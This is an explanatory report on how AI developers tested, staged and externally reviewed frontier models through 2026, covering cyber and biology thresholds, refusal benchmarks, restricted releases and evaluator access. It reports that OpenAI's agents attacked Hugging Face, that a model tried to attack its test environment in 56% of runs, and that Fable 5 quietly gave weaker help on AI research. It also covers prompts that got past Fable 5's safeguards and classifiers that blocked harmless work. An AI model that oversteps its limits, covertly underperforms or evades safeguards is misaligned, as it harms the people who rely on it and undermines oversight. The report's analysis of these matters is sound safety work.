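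Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, wrote that by the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all gone from claiming that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities to claiming that their safeguards were good enough. He had never thought their test results supported the earlier claim. To check the new one, outsiders have to find out whether the safeguards work and whether the company keeps them switched on. He found decent evidence about safeguards against misuse from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, found almost none from DeepMind, and thought xAI's claims were dubious. Public test results are of limited use if the developer doesn't also publish evidence about its safeguards.

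### A finding of danger

OpenAI went beyond precaution with GPT-6 Astra. It had been planning as though each new model might reach its "High" level of cyber risk, and it first treated a model as "High" in February 2026. The higher "Critical" threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems without human help, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

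OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Astra results and a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

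OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and combined them into working attacks. After this further testing, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

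This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had about ChatGPT agent, partly because testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works. For the same reason, cyber thresholds are probably easier to enforce than biological ones.

OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra two days later, at first restricting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, which left 8.5% for the other safeguards to catch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the protections might also pause or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. As far as the public can tell, OpenAI did what its framework required at "Critical",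 but OpenAI itself judged that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Below the higher threshold

By September 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and released it with ASL-3 protections, but found that it did not reach CB-2. Even so, it restricted some dual-use biology research, giving Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 had and stricter handling than a simple reading of the thresholds would suggest.

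The CB-2 finding is harder to assess because Anthropic had changed what the threshold meant. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi described how the wording had moved from significantly helping attackers in general to replacing scarce, world-class human experts. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card. thezvi is right that the new threshold is harder to cross. A model that saved a capable team a year of work, without replacing a leading virologist, might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

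In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but described this judgement as much less clear than its others. MCNAIR reviewed the same finding for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, using public evidence, and pointed out how heavily Anthropic depended on tests run by people. Such tests are probably closer to real research than a set of questions, but they take longer and outsiders can't easily repeat them.

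Anthropic then applied its result for Opus 5.5 to less capable models. It reasoned that Sonnet 5.5 could not have reached CB-2 if Opus 5.5 had not, and it ran only automated tests of weapons-related ability on the small Claude Haiku 5.5. This saves effort and is usually reasonable, but a mistake about the strongest model would carry over to the others. Overall ability also isn't a perfect guide to specific skills. Haiku 5.5 made better predictions than two larger models on one part of a test involving RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells, although Anthropic noted that the model struggled to use those predictions.

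### Shortened tests and late system cards

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

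Automation plausibly explains part of the change, since a computer can run and mark thousands of questions overnight. It doesn't help much with red-teaming by experts, who need time to learn how a new model behaves. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested a slightly earlier version than the one it released, and that OpenAI considered the two practically identical. OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so it did not break a commitment by shortening the tests.

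Under the White House commitments of 2023, Google agreed to report on every significant public release within scope. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, but published no model card (its term for a system card) until mid-April. A Google product leader told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and it was among the strongest in the world. The most reasonable rating is "kept in weaker form", because Google did publish a report, about three weeks late.

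OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because the model was "not a frontier model". This is a better excuse than Google's, because OpenAI already had stronger models and the 2023 commitments exempt models behind the frontier. Still, many software companies were about to build products on GPT-4.1, and a short card would have taken OpenAI little work. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version.

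xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote on X that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. It announced only in August that the model might have dangerous biological and chemical abilities and needed safeguards, according to Stein-Perlman. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so it had not made the same promise to report on each release. But this was the most worrying of the delays, because people had been using the model for weeks before xAI disclosed a risk that it considered serious enough to require protection.

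### How well the tests measure real risk

The best direct evidence on biological uplift comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Some of the 153 novices in the trial could use language models, while the others had only the internet. All of them attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. 5.2% of the people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The difference is about one person, so the trial gives no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence.

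The partial results were a little more favourable to the models. People with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out the possibility that the models turned novices into competent virologists, but not a modest benefit. It also tested only models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

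These results contrast with those of the written tests, on which models from the same period outscored most specialists. Answering a question about a failed experiment doesn't require noticing the failure or having the manual skill to repeat the experiment. Developers who rely on question sets are therefore likely to overestimate what a novice could do with a model. This error is tolerable when it leads to extra safeguards, and it supports describing the 2025 ratings as precautionary. The safeguards may still have been necessary, since an attacker may be more skilled or more patient than a volunteer in a summer trial.

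SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested whether released models refuse dangerous requests, comparing 52 models from ten major developers on 542 prompts written by specialists. Some prompts asked for information that a model should give to nobody, others for information that only vetted researchers should get, and the rest were harmless. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from below 10% to nearly 100%. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest rate was 75%. A developer can therefore make a model much safer without making it useless to biologists.

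BioTIER measures whether a model refuses, not whether its answer would have helped anyone, and SecureBio hasn't yet added jailbreak tests. SecureBio has also advised both OpenAI and Anthropic on their threat models, so it isn't fully independent of them, though some of the benchmark's results are unflattering to them.

The comparison also shows a limit to what any single company can achieve by keeping its promises. No open-weight model refused even half the dangerous prompts, and SecureBio estimates that these models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability. An attacker refused by Claude or ChatGPT can download a slightly weaker model that is less likely to refuse. Strict safeguards on a leading model still keep its extra ability from attackers, but that benefit may last only a few months.

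Refusals also changed while SecureBio was finishing its study. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added new checks, without an increase in refusals of harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing less, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A launch-day system card can therefore be out of date within three months, even if the model's name stays the same.

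## Staged release from GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

Developers can't be sure from pre-launch tests what users will do with a model, but releasing it in stages can reduce that uncertainty. OpenAI first tried this on a large scale in 2019 with GPT-2, when the main worries were fake news and spam. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were staging the release of models that could break into well-protected computers.

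### What a developer can stage

A developer can stage the strength of a model's safeguards as well as its size, features and users. It can start with safeguards so strict that they block many harmless requests, and relax them later. It can also release the weights last, as Google DeepMind did when it offered its biological model AlphaFold 3 through a website before giving academics the weights.

To make a stage useful, the developer should state why it is holding something back, so that others can tell when the reason no longer applies, and publish in advance what it must find before widening access. It also needs a way to return to narrower access if the findings are bad, and enough time to watch what the first users do. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

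*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose a model's early users, partly because testers who depend on a developer for access may be afraid to publish unflattering results. In the cases below, the developers nearly always chose the early users themselves.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It called this an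 experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, not to release anything further. It adopted the plan for a gradual release in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revised stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, presents the February release as the first step of a staged plan, which makes it sound more planned than it was.

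The table shows the four releases by number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. OpenAI at first gave slightly lower counts for the smaller models. The scores come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found news stories generated by the models.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
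| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Cornell was one of four research partners that got early access to the larger models. In the first experiment, Cornell's researchers picked the most readable samples by hand. People found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles. The researchers then automated the selection, which was closer to how a large disinformation campaign would run, and got the scores in the table.

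OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest model. This was sensible for the final step, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public. But the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with that model, which OpenAI had released in August.

Two other partners studied bias in GPT-2's output and how well statistical methods could detect that output. The fourth, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, further trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material. These versions produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. Extremists with some technical skill could therefore have misused the model, although the experiment did not show that any were trying to.

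OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time. In August, it had written that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A website using a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts as machine-written. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, but it released the model anyway, having never made detection a condition of release.

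OpenAI's staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Most of these people seemed to lack the skill to do much. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that state-backed groups would be far harder to observe, so the monitoring mainly showed what amateurs were doing. They also believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the talk, so OpenAI's public warning had apparently alerted some of the people it was worried about to the model.

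Meanwhile, other researchers were building their own versions of GPT-2. OpenAI had expected this and hoped only to limit how many groups could publish a similar model early on. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Others followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face held back some of its models, and GROVER's developers released their similar system in steps.

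By November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release, so the competing models don't seem to have sped up the final stage. But they had removed most of the reason to wait. OpenAI could not have reversed any stage of the release, because it published the weights for every model size.

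Some AI researchers regarded the original decision as a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Caution is the better explanation, because OpenAI spent nine months on the process, negotiated access agreements with outside researchers and published findings that did not favour release. A stunt would have required none of this after the February headlines. Still, the decision did bring OpenAI publicity, and the fears about this model look exaggerated in hindsight. The company also had little to lose commercially, since it was not yet selling access to its language models.

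OpenAI kept its promise to return to the subject within six months, but it did worse at setting criteria for further releases. In May it listed the factors it was weighing, including how easy each model was to use, how soon others might copy it, signs of misuse and demand for beneficial uses. It never said how much evidence of misuse would stop the next release. It came closest in August, when it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans.

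### From model size to controlled access

With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its leading models. It offered GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI first admitted developers from a waiting list, then dropped the list in late 2021. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI could now stage access by user and by type of use, watch for abuse, and cut off an account or change a filter at any time.

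The API also suited OpenAI's business, because the company could charge for every request and competitors could not simply copy the model. Safety and revenue both favoured keeping the weights private, so this choice is weak evidence of which mattered more to the company. The two conflict when a developer has to decide how quickly to admit more paying customers. An API also makes a model easier to use, including for people who want to misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that a simple public API for generating text in bulk could enable misuse by unskilled people.

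A developer can control a hosted model only while its weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, which ended the hosted-only stage before Stability AI had decided to end it.

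### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

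Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared more large-scale, AI-driven cyberattacks. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

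The reason for this stage was much clearer than in 2019, because the flaws were real and software companies could confirm and fix them. By 2 June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity during the observation period. This was evidence of the model's value to defenders, but established companies repairing their own code could not test whether new safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic planned to test its safeguards first on an Opus model, which would pose less risk.

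Anthropic's published condition for wider release was progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", but Anthropic did not specify how much progress would be enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It also stated that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards that a general release would need.

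One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had initially deemed Mythos too dangerous to release. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that safeguards had to be both strong and precise. The ones it launched a week later were strong, by its own account, but imprecise, and they blocked a great deal of harmless work. Anthropic therefore did not meet its condition if precision was required, but may have met it if strength was enough. The wording allows both readings, so the condition is rated "cannot be verified".

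A rival with an equal model does not seem to have forced the release. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so by its own estimate it still had time. Anthropic's influence on OpenAI is easier to see. Business Today (2026) described OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced on 30 April, as a response to Mythos Preview.

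### Claude Fable 5 and the government's suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, and the general public got Fable 5. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 as too risky, the system passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one.

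Anthropic disclosed in its system card that the models would, without telling the user, give less effective help with developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and agreed to make the restriction visible. Users can't report that a safeguard is too broad if they don't know it has affected their work.

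On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

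According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

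Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor. It reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and did not publish the prompts in its post. Still, the claim is specific, and Amazon or the government could have contradicted it. If it is right, the suspension prevented little harm, because those other models remained on sale. Officials may have worried instead that people who had found one way past the safeguards would soon find more serious ones.

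Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more ordinary programming. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Public access returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about serious bypasses.

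Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from customers worldwide on the day it received the order, which showed that a developer can recall a hosted model after release. But the suspension had serious gaps as a safety procedure. The order did not explain the danger in any detail, and there was no published standard Anthropic could meet to restore access. Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases.

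### Relaxing Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5 went on sale with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explained that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. The company had considered waiting for a more precise classifier, but that would have delayed the whole product by weeks or months, so it released the model for other uses and accepted that biologists would be frustrated.

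Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted inside and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

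This is a sensible way to stage safeguards, because a first version that is too strict mainly causes inconvenience, whereas one that is too lenient might help someone make a weapon. But the 85% figure measures only how much more convenient the model became. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not report how often the classifier failed to, or publish beforehand what error rate would justify the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much risk the wider access added.

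Anthropic relaxed the cyber safeguards on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1, two months after the government had lifted its controls. The company reported 60% fewer false alarms, partly because users could now ask the model to find software flaws, which was the main behaviour in the Amazon report. Users still could not ask it to write attacks that exploit those flaws.

Customers had been pressing for a change like this. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Competition can therefore influence how strict a safeguard remains, even when it doesn't determine the launch date. That pressure doesn't make the change wrong, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them.

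### GPT-6 Astra

While the possible "Critical" cyber rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release in August, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra itself attacking systems without permission. To test for unauthorized attacks by the model, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

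The public rollout began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI announced the next step before it could have learned much from the first. A few days may be enough to catch a technical fault, but that is very little time to discover misuse. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* described users' frustration at the staggered rollout, and Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

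OpenAI set a more substantial limit on who could use Astra's strongest cyber functions. It planned to extend access from the first testers to more defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue, but its announcement gave no date and no standard that the first testers' experience had to meet before the expansion. Elsewhere in the product, OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered high-risk than to other customers.

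OpenAI had a financial reason to widen this access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. Competition may also have affected the timing, since OpenAI announced Astra as coming soon on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, but there is no direct evidence that a rival's launch determined when Astra came out. The August delay suggests that OpenAI was willing to lose some time, and it later shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

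### Programmes for vetted users

Restricted access has become a lasting part of how OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models. In mid-April 2026, OpenAI introduced a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, along with $10 million in grants for vetted security organisations. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed two weeks later. Dataconomy (2026) contrasted OpenAI's aim of making defensive tools widely available with Anthropic's decision to start with around 50 organisations.

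Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, so that security teams can apply for the access that suits their work, and it moved Glasswing members into one of them. A separate programme covers life scientists. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still limits the model of that name to vetted organisations, but its price starts at $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview.

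Vetting will become harder as these programmes grow. Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A company can examine 200 well-known applicants closely, but with a thousand times as many it would have to rely much more on automated checks, and a stolen account or a dishonest employee would be harder to notice. Keeping programmes narrow also has a drawback, because an attacker can target a small hospital's software even if the hospital does not qualify for access.

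The table lists what each developer restricted and how the restriction ended.

| Case | What the developer held back | From whom | For how long | What ended the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The three larger models | The public; research partners got early access to the largest two | Three, six and nine months after the announcement | OpenAI's judgement, after partner studies and little sign of misuse |
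| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model | Everyone except about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks until the public got a model of the same class | The release of Fable 5 with new safeguards |
| Fable 5 suspension | The whole model | All customers | 19 days until public access returned | The government lifted its controls after Anthropic added a classifier |
| Fable 5, biology | Almost all biology answers | All Fable 5 users | About eight weeks for everyday questions; professional research stayed blocked | A more precise classifier |
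| Fable 5, finding software flaws | Help with finding flaws | All Fable 5 users | 12 weeks | The release of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, general use | The whole model | Paying users outside the Daybreak programme | Days, according to OpenAI's plan | A schedule announced at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber functions | The strongest cyber functions | Everyone except a small group of testers | No end date given at launch | OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, without a published criterion |

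## External review before and after release

In nearly all of these releases, the developer decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Outside reviewers can challenge that judgement, but their influence depends on who chooses and pays them, what they can see, how long they have before launch, whether they may publish without the company's approval, and whether their findings can stop a release.

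### A few days before launch

SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the BioTIER comparison of refusals, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for reporting evaluators' working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard's guidance, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

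Four days may be enough to find a serious problem, but a clean result is weak evidence that none exists, especially in biology, where OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent assumed an attacker working with the model for weeks. OpenAI had warned on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it had good reason to involve outside testers early, though it may not have had a finished version to give them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expects the problem to get worse.

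The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers for money, but they can test unreleased models only if developers agree. The American centre, under its earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. They published each report only after the model was released, and neither institute had the power to block a release.

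### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic let readers compare an outside finding with what the company did next. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. This risk includes more than misuse, but a model that could do research unaided could also do it for a weapons programme.

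METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had considered only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

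METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes. The review therefore seems to have improved the report, but it came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR was also reassured partly by what had happened after the model's public release, which is evidence that isn't available before a release.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did discuss how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic still thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators,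 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was literally defensible, but it implied that the speed-up was much further below two than Anthropic's own figures indicated.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after that date, a delay that removes much of the value of an early warning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded by promising a company report "in the coming weeks" on its pace of progress and its position under its safety framework, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

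METR published that review alongside a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. When they included other developers' models in the benchmark analysis, their estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

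METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also reported that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that such self-reports are hard to calibrate.

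METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check it and have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.

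### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another nonprofit, investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

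OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders publish an account of a serious failure within about six weeks. But they investigated only one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since alleged in a lawsuit that it was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". If he is right, the published investigation covered only a small part of the problem. By November, METR had also stress-tested the monitors that watch OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had provisionally agreed to another round.

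### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

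Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The comparison makes the AI proposal look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary document. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. This wording allows them to use either an auditor, who usually checks a company against an agreed standard, or an evaluator, who may only test a model. The companies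 also choose their own reviewers, so the quality of this safeguard depends heavily on whom they pick.

A proposed industry standards body might be harder for a company to ignore. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers and can fine its members or expel them from the industry. In mid-September the AI body was still only being discussed, and if it tested models but could not impose penalties, it would lack what makes the financial regulator effective. Elon Musk separately suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's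 models before release, although such testers would have little independence despite their expertise.

### What the evaluators got

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a step towards the company's September promise and also mentions the accord. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the terms of four of the arrangements.

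| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
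| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
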